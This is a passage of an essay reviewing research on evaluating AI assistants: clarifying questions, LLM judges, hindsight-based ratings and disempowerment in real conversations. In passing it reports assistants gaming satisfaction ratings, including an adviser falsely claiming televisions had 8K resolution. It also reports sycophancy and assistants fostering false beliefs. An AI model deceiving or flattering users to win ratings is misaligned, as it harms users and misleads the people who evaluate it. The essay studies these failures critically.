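*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), a later study of real chat logs, found that users clarified something in 6 percent of their turns and assistants in 2 percent. The assistants often acknowledged what users said, which in this study included repeating part of the request. So they often gave users a cue that makes people feel understood, but seldom asked the questions that would have helped them understand the request.

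In ordinary conversations, newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) removed information from real requests. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications became "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro asked a question for fewer than 11 percent of these requests.

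*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that on long computer tasks, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Claude did better than GPT-5.2 despite asking less, although the models also differ in other ways. *LHAW* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the trials in which it asked any.

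A model that can recognize an ambiguous question may still answer it without asking what the user meant. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models on trivia questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked to judge whether such a question was ambiguous, most of the models could often tell that it was, though they also misjudged many clear questions. When simply given the question, they typically answered it more than 95 percent of the time.

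### Training models to ask

If models can often spot a gap, a developer might just tell them to ask about it. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, and also trained the same model with their own method.

| Qwen3.5-27B | Asked when the request was very vague | Asked when the request was complete |
|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Told to ask questions | 47.2% | 42.8% |
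| Trained to ask | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The instruction made the model ask questions far more often, but almost regardless of whether it needed to. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a similar problem in an untrained model, which asked questions in 52 percent of the cases that needed none and failed to ask in 74 percent of the ambiguous ones. Most of its questions were offers, such as offering to add an item to the shopping cart.

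Training has to overcome the fact that a question, judged by itself, looks like a poor reply. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, therefore score a reply by what happens afterwards. A second model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns, several times over. Software scores each resulting conversation, and the reply's reward is the average:

reward(reply) = E[task success − length penalty + engagement]

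An LLM judge scores engagement. Suppose, for illustration, that half of travellers want slow days. If the assistant guesses the pace, its plan succeeds half the time and scores 0.5 for task success. A question scores nothing at first because it contains no plan. But if the traveller's answer lets the assistant succeed 90 percent of the time, and the penalty for the extra turn is 0.1, the question is worth 0.8. Training on these rewards makes the assistant more likely to ask.

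Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. Its accuracy on hard maths problems with simulated users rose from 11 to 16.5 percent, while instructing the model to be proactive, without this training, raised it to 12.5 percent. On a separate test, the trained model asked for clarification on 53 percent of ambiguous questions, up from 16 percent, but it also answered fewer clear ones directly (72 percent, down from 90).

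In the study, 201 people then each wrote a document with one of the three versions. Compared with the original model, the trained one raised satisfaction by 17.6 percent and cut the time people spent by 10.4 percent. Participants also judged the quality of their own documents, so the study can't show whether the documents were better or the writers were only more pleased with them.

Zhang and colleagues map out possible conversations in advance, so they don't have to run a simulated user throughout training. They then compare several questions the assistant could ask at each point. A question scores well if it brings out missing information and leads to a better final answer. After training, the model's answers to the vaguest requests scored 0.67 out of 1 for covering the user's unstated wishes, up from 0.38. But the simulated user cooperatively answered every relevant question, which real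 people may not do.

### An experiment with planted errors

All of this research is about whether clarifying questions improve the assistant's answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how the questions affect the person who reads the answer.

Each of 180 participants used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip to New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a firm requirement with a preference that the participant hadn't yet stated. In one case, someone needed a smart lock installed within a week and might prefer to fit it themselves or pay a professional.

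For half the participants, the assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts before answering. For the other half, it answered immediately and chose between the possible preferences at random. Everyone received one correct answer and two that each broke one stated requirement. The faulty answers still followed every preference participants had given in reply to the questions. For example, a participant who wanted to fit the lock themselves might get a plan for doing so that used a bracket that took two weeks to arrive.

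Participants could find each fault by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask for.

| | No questions | After questions |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1–7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
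| Time spent reviewing an answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which participants named the fault | 38% | 30% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the last (p = 0.14). The participants' general trust in the assistant didn't change significantly either. They seem to have decided that these particular answers needed less checking, without concluding that the assistant was more reliable in general.

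The rise in felt understanding was partly justified, because the assistant did know more about these participants' preferences. But they rated whether it understood "which requirements and preferences mattered to me", and it broke requirements equally often in both groups. Participants apparently assumed that because it understood their preferences, it understood their requirements too.

Clarifying questions raised acceptance by 15 percentage points for correct answers and 13 for faulty ones. They made people more willing to accept an answer, but not noticeably better or worse at telling correct answers from faulty ones. Some of the increase for faulty answers probably has nothing to do with checking. Without questions, a participant might reject a faulty answer because the assistant had guessed their preferences wrongly, and never notice the fault. Participants asked for changes based on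 preference in 19 percent of answers without questions, compared with 11 percent with them. When Zheng and colleagues looked only at the paragraphs that contained the faults, acceptance rose from 57 to 66 percent, which was not significant.

People clearly accepted more faulty answers after clarifying questions, but it is less clear that they overlooked more faults. The rate at which they named faults fell from 38 to 30 percent, which could be due to chance, though the study was too small to rule out a real effect of that size.

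### Errors in the matters the assistant asked about

Participants who answered the assistant's questions accepted 60 percent of the faulty answers when the fault concerned something the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it concerned something else. They named the fault in 23 percent of the answers in the first case and 37 percent in the second. Both differences were significant.

When the fault concerned something the assistant hadn't asked about, participants did about as well as those who got no questions, who accepted 39 percent of faulty answers and named the fault in 38 percent. Nearly all of the extra acceptance therefore involved topics the assistant had asked about. Participants who had said they would fit the lock themselves, and then read a plan that had them doing so, were less likely to object to the delivery date.

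Zheng and colleagues offer two main explanations. The exchange may have made people feel that installation was settled, even though they had discussed only who would do it. Or people may have looked less closely at a paragraph because it suited them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because paragraphs on topics the assistant had asked about always matched the participant's choice, while the others followed a random option. Researchers could survey everyone's preferences a week earlier, give everyone matching answers, and have the assistant ask only half of them questions. If that half still accepted more faults, the exchange itself would be responsible.

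### When a question is worth asking

In the experiment, Zheng and colleagues planted the same number of faults in both groups, so clarifying questions couldn't prevent any. In ordinary use they can, and the acceptance rates give a rough idea of how many they need to prevent to make up for the reduced checking. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 answers are faulty. People would accept about 8 of the faulty ones without questions (39 percent) and about 10 with questions (52 percent). If questions also reduced the number of faulty answers to 15, people would again accept about 8. By this estimate, questions need to prevent a quarter of the faults.

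Whether clarifying questions can help depends on what the instructions leave out. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave computer tasks to agents based on GPT-5.6 and other recent models, leaving out either the goal, the background information or the rules about what an agent may do. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of an answer from how the same agents performed with complete instructions. Answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the goal was missing, preventing just over a quarter of the failures, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent when the rules were missing.

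The agents rarely asked about missing rules, probably because they could finish the work without them. They completed 77.5 percent of those tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but broke a rule every time. An assistant that asks only when it is stuck won't catch such errors.

These calculations use acceptance rates from low-stakes choices in which nobody had to live with the lock or the flat, and people may check more carefully when they do. Still, a clarifying question is most likely to be worthwhile when the request lacks information that determines the answer, as in the medical conversations where people left out a crucial symptom. It is least worthwhile when the request is complete and the main danger is that the assistant will ignore part of it. The question doesn't prevent that error, and it may reassure the user about the part that needs checking.

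Reduced checking also has benefits. People who answered clarifying questions asked for fewer changes to answers that were already correct, and they spent 26 seconds less reviewing each answer, not counting the time they took to answer the questions. Checking less may be worthwhile if faults are rare and easy to fix, but it isn't when the missed fault is that a flat requires a deposit of two months' rent and the tenant can afford only one.

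### Keeping the questions and the checking

Zheng and colleagues propose that assistants show which parts of an answer reflect the user's preferences, which requirements the assistant has checked and which conclusions rest on assumptions. They have not tested any of these changes. They warn against only marking a topic as covered, since that could strengthen the false impression that nothing remains to be checked.

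An assistant could also check its own work more thoroughly on the topics it has asked about, where users are least likely to notice a mistake. In the lock example, it would compare the two-week delivery time with the one-week deadline before replying. This requires no effort from the user, but it works only for requirements that the assistant knows about and can verify.

Their remaining proposal is to also ask a question after the answer, such as whether the proposed schedule meets each of the user's requirements. They cite earlier research that found that making people deliberate can reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but that people rate such systems less favourably. A developer who judged this design by satisfaction ratings might therefore remove it even if it worked.

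## What evaluations can use besides satisfaction ratings

An evaluator can check the store's database to see whether both T-shirt orders changed, instead of asking the shopper whether he is satisfied. But someone has to write such a check for every kind of task, and no database records whether an itinerary suits a traveller. Evaluators therefore also use ratings they collect later, users' behaviour, and language models that read the conversation.

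### Judges that see what the system did

Many developers compare versions of a new customer-service agent using two language models. One plays the customers, and the other, an LLM judge, scores the conversations. The developer releases whichever version scores higher. Bodhwani and colleagues, whose human raters liked failed conversations as much as successful ones, also tested this procedure. They ran 25 agents, based on 14 models from six companies, through about 3,700 retail and airline conversations and compared the judge's scores with checks of the actual results.

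Two kinds of judge evaluated the agent. One saw the customer's task and everything the agent did, including its changes to orders, and gave most weight to whether the agent had followed policy and resolved the request. The other saw only the messages and rated how the conversation felt, as a shopper might.

| What the judge assessed | Failure rate among conversations it rated satisfactory | Failure rate among all conversations | AUC |
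|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the agent's actions | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |
| How the conversation felt | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |

Conversations that the first judge approved failed half as often as conversations in general. Those that the second judge approved failed slightly less often than the overall rate, but across its whole scale, that judge was no better than chance at telling successes from failures, as measured by AUC. In the shopper's case, a judge that saw the agent's actions could notice that the agent had changed only one of the orders. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the difference between the judges to the evidence each saw. But the judges also had different instructions, so the comparison can't show how well a judge that read only the messages would do if it tried to work out whether the task had succeeded.

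The better judge was also strict, withholding approval from almost half of the roughly 2,200 conversations that had succeeded. It approved 1,460 conversations, of which 1,168 had succeeded and 20 percent had failed. That failure rate was higher in the sample that people also rated, which included the deliberately crippled agents. There, 48 percent of the conversations this judge approved had failed, compared with 57 percent of all conversations in the sample.

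Developers mostly use these scores to choose between agents. When the agents' true success rates differed by at least ten percentage points, the judge ranked the worse agent higher in fewer than 1 percent of pairs. When the rates were closer, it did so in 31 percent (27 of 87), with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 50 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the judge may have done little better than chance on these pairs. This is a serious weakness because a developer deciding whether to release an update is usually comparing two similar agents.

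Some of these mistakes may be due to noise in the checks rather than the judge. Most of the measured success rates had a standard error of 3 or 4 points, so the checks can't reliably identify the better of two agents that are only a few points apart. Averaging the scores of four judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong. Letting the judge decline to choose when the difference in scores could be due to chance lowered the error rate to 14.8 percent, but the judge then ranked fewer than half of the close pairs.

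Bodhwani and colleagues recommend a procedure called "calibrate-then-trust". A developer first runs the judge on a representative set of tasks with verified outcomes, to learn how far apart two agents must be for its ranking to be reliable. The developer can then use the judge alone for routine comparisons, at about $0.60 per decision. The developer repeats the audit whenever the judge or the simulated customer changes, a new kind of agent is tested, or two agents are too close for the judge to rank reliably. The simulated customers should include difficult ones. In one test, agents completed 47 percent of tasks for the standard customer but only 27 percent for a mix that included rude, distracted and suspicious people.

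Correcting the judge's scores with a formula would be simpler, but it did not work. Adjusting for the customer's personality raised the correlation between scores and true success from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the formula, but the correlation was 0.68 for types of customer the formula had not seen. Checking whether the conversation ended normally takes no extra work and catches agents that stop halfway. However, 96.5 percent of the failures in the main test were in conversations that had ended normally.

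The procedure requires some tasks whose outcomes can be checked. The customers and their requests were artificial, so a judge that passes the audit could still do worse with real customers.

### Rating after the outcome is known

The Lisbon traveller who rates a plan before the trip is making a prediction, and the assistant can influence it. If the assistant wrongly says that the museum opens on Mondays, the traveller looks forward to Monday and rates the plan accordingly. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that training on such ratings rewards an assistant for raising false hopes. They distinguish two values, where utility means how well things turn out for the user:

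foresight value = E[utility | what the user believes after the conversation]

hindsight value = E[utility | a model of the world that is independent of the assistant's claims]

The false claim about the museum raises the first value but not the second. Letting real people act on bad advice to collect better ratings would be slow and unethical, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. After a customer makes a choice, a language model predicts what would happen next, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing that prediction. The simulation may be wrong, but the assistant can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. It could still learn to recommend things that the simulation overrates.

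Evaluators don't have to wait indefinitely. Liang and colleagues prove that the error from ignoring later consequences shrinks exponentially as the evaluation covers a longer period, provided that later consequences count for less. For example, if each day counts 10 percent less than the day before, everything after the first 30 days makes up about 4 percent of the total weight. Giving later consequences less weight is more reasonable for a holiday than for a decision about surgery.

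They tested the method by training small Llama models as shopping advisers. A customer needed a certain feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and had to ask the adviser which of three products had it. Utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the product lacked the feature. Otherwise, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying €1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost €1,000 would give a utility of 0.8.

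With simulated customers, one adviser trained on immediate ratings reached an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average utility was −0.71. In one example, an adviser trained this way falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Training on hindsight ratings lowered the average rating to 0.41 but raised utility to 0.18.

Two hundred people then shopped with one of two advisers. They rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

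| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (choosing to return the purchase) | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either adviser, although one left customers much worse off. Immediate ratings correlated significantly with utility for the adviser trained on hindsight, but not for the other. This suggests that a rating can be informative about some assistants but not others, and that training an assistant on a rating may make the rating useless for evaluating that assistant.

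The participants read prewritten answers and spent no money, and the "outcome" was a statement of whether the product had the feature. A language model also supplied the ratings used in training. The experiment is good evidence that people revise their ratings when they learn the facts, but weaker evidence that simulated consequences would work for advice about a job or a marriage, where there is no list of correct answers to check against.

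### Ratings by users who have acted on advice

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines ratings of advice in real conversations with Claude. It looks for disempowerment, which it defines as a conversation leaving someone holding false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really their own, or acting in ways that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might declare someone's partner manipulative after hearing one side of an argument, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

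A single conversation rarely shows whether any of this happened, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for it. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type. Moderate or severe potential of any type appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in fewer than 1 percent of those about software.

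The researchers then applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The table compares the share of thumbs-up with the average for all rated conversations.

| | Disempowerment was possible | There were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
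| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Anthropic, which developed Claude and employs two of the researchers, says in its summary that users tend to view these exchanges favourably in the moment but rate them poorly once they appear to have acted on them. The study compared ratings of different conversations, so it doesn't show that the same people changed their minds, though the summary makes it sound that way. The signs that an action had gone wrong also often included regret, such as a user writing "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. Someone who has just written that is unlikely to click thumbs-up, so the low ratings partly result from how the researchers identified these cases.

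The exception for false beliefs is more important for designing evaluations. Users who adopted a false belief and seemed to act on it still gave above-average ratings, and most went on believing it. A later rating is better than an immediate one only if the person has since found out what went wrong. The Lisbon traveller will find the museum closed, but if an assistant convinces the man that his sister is exploiting him, he may stop speaking to her and never learn that it was untrue.

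Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies would encourage disempowering ones. They used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. The share of such replies hardly changed, so the reward model neither filtered them out nor amplified them as users' thumbs-up might.

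Follow-up ratings have practical problems too. Many users won't answer a survey weeks later, and those who do may be unusually pleased or angry. By the time the traveller gets home, the developer may have replaced the model that planned the trip.

### What users do next

Users' behaviour in conversations is easier to collect because they produce it anyway. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that in longer conversations, more than half of users' later messages contain some feedback on what the assistant has said. Attempts to improve a model with this feedback had mixed results.

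In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tried to detect dissatisfaction from the user's next message. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8 percent came directly after such a reply. They scored each detector by average precision, roughly the share of flagged messages that followed a dissatisfying reply, averaged over stricter and looser settings. Guessing would score 17.8 percent, and the best detectors scored about 33 percent.

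Even that modest result depended little on what users wrote in response, since the same type of detector scored 32 percent when it read only ChatGPT's reply. Similar messages can also mean different things. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick, marked the reply as dissatisfying, and then wrote "5 more". A Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme, but had not marked its reply as dissatisfying.

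Better detectors may well be possible, and they would be useful because most users never rate anything. But Saito and colleagues trained and tested theirs on users' reports of dissatisfaction, so even a perfect detector of this kind would only predict what users would have said if asked. It would correctly classify the shopper as satisfied even though one of his orders was wrong.

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. It found a failure in 63 percent of the conversations. In 79 percent of the failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One of the most common types was the "silent mismatch", in which the AI pursues a different goal from the user's but its answer is plausible enough that nobody remarks on it. The Lisbon plan with six sights a day would be an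 example.

The 79 percent figure exaggerates how often users let a failure pass. In 63 percent of conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, 50 percent of failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old messages. These models failed much less often. Most of their remaining failures were still invisible, which was inevitable because the users never saw the new answers. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94 percent of the labels, which shows that the labelling was consistent but not that it was accurate.

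What users do after they know the outcome is more informative than their next message. A shopper who returns a T-shirt or contacts the store again has probably found a problem. Developers should be more careful about treating continued use as a success. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that if people seek more advice from an AI, their use has changed, but this doesn't show whether they are better off.

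### An evaluation for a travel assistant

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to replace a travel assistant with a friendlier version. The developer recruits 800 people who are really planning a trip and randomly assigns 400 to each version.

1. Each traveller sends a request. Before the reply appears, they write a note of everything they want from the trip, including what the message left out, and mark the wishes that are essential.
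2. The assistant writes the plan without seeing the note. In a separate copy of the conversation, so that the plan isn't affected, it also lists what it thinks the traveller wants.
3. The traveller reads the plan and rates from 1 to 7 how well the assistant understood them.
4. Reviewers who can't see the rating compare the assistant's list with the note. They also check the plan's prices and opening hours, and whether it meets every essential wish.
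5. After the trip, the traveller says which parts of the plan they followed and rates it again.

Felt understanding is the share of travellers who give a rating of 5 or more in step 3. Comprehension of intent is the share of unstated wishes that appear on the assistant's list, and task success is the share of plans that pass every check. The results below are invented.

| | Current version | Friendlier version |
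|---|---|---|
| Travellers who felt understood | 280 of 400 (70%) | 340 of 400 (85%) |
| Unstated wishes recovered | 56% | 55% |
| Plans that passed every check | 240 of 400 (60%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |
| Failed plans among travellers who felt understood | 84 of 280 (30%) | 170 of 340 (50%) |

A developer who saw only the first row would release the friendlier version, although its plans fail more often. The measured difference in task success is ten points, but with this many travellers the true difference is probably between 3 and 17.

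The second row shows that both versions recovered about the same share of unstated wishes, so the friendlier one probably doesn't misread people more often. To find the cause, the reviewers should check whether it ignores wishes on its own list or gets more prices and opening hours wrong. They should also count the wishes it invented. If comprehension had fallen as well, they would look first at how it interprets requests.

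In the last row, the current version's plans failed for 30 percent of travellers who felt understood, compared with 40 percent of all travellers, so feeling understood is a modest sign of success. For the friendlier version, both figures are 50 percent, so feeling understood does not help predict whether the plan works. A developer who had confirmed that ratings were informative would need to check again after the change.

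The ratings from step 5 test the checks. If a plan passes every check and the traveller comes home exhausted, something was missing from the note or the checks. If travellers happily follow plans that failed the checks, the reviewers may have been too strict.

This is too much work for every small update. For those, the developer could use an LLM judge, calibrated by having it score the same 800 conversations, as Bodhwani and colleagues suggest. Real travellers are worth the expense for calibration because simulated ones might never make the vague requests that cause the most trouble. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, simulated patients did far better than real people.

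### Users as the authority on their own needs

One objection is that users know best what they need, so if a traveller is happy with the plan for their own holiday, a reviewer with a checklist shouldn't call it a failure.

The objection is right about what the traveller wants, and the evaluation's standard comes from the traveller's own note. If the traveller wants six sights a day, a plan with six sights passes. But the traveller's wishes don't affect whether the museum opens on Mondays. Similarly, the shopper is the authority on which T-shirts he wants, but he can't tell from the chat whether the agent changed both orders. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, customers lowered their own ratings once they knew what they had bought. Using the later rating doesn't overrule them, because it is also their judgement, made with better information.

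The objection is stronger when evaluators go beyond a person's stated wishes. Sharma and colleagues counted regularly asking Claude what to do as potential disempowerment, but acknowledge that the favourable ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who hates planning may be glad to let an assistant decide everything, and may never regret it. An evaluator can reasonably report how often this happens, but needs evidence from the users themselves, such as later regret, before calling it harm.

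Satisfaction ratings are still useful in an evaluation. They are the most direct measure of whether users found an assistant clear, respectful or comforting, and they can help evaluators choose between two versions that do equally well on the task. Complaints can also show reviewers where to look and reveal wishes that nobody thought to write down. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend that developers require good results on both satisfaction and task completion before releasing an agent. Requiring both matters most when developers also train the agent on the satisfaction score.

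### When no outcome can be verified

If a man asks an assistant to help him reply to a request from his sister, nothing that happens later will prove that the advice was good, because she may be hurt by even a kind refusal or forgive a clumsy one. But if he writes down beforehand that he has already decided to say no, a reviewer can check whether the assistant realised this and whether its draft refuses.

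Evaluators can ask people with no stake in the matter to judge the advice itself. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), expert raters ranked four anonymous replies to a request for advice, first by overall quality and then by how much the person would benefit from following each one for several months. The second ranking could reveal replies that are pleasant to read but bad to follow. The raters are less likely than the user to be swayed by flattery, but they are still predicting the benefit, and they know only what the user wrote.

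Evaluations can also follow people over time and record what happens to them instead of forecasting it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 adults in the United States to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. The study measured how well people felt the AI understood them, whether they acted on its advice, how much time they spent with others and how well they felt other people understood them. This design can reveal when an assistant that people enjoy talking to harms their relationships.

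Evaluations need random assignment because people who are already struggling may use an assistant more. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* describes a four-week study by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned type of chatbot conversation had no significant effect on the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but because the amount of use wasn't assigned, the study can't show that the extra use caused them.

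A randomised study can show which kind of assistant tends to serve people better, but not whether the man was right to turn his sister away. An evaluator of his conversation could report that the assistant correctly identified that he had decided, that he felt understood, and that a month later he was still glad he had sent the message. Averaging these findings into one score would hide cases where they conflict.
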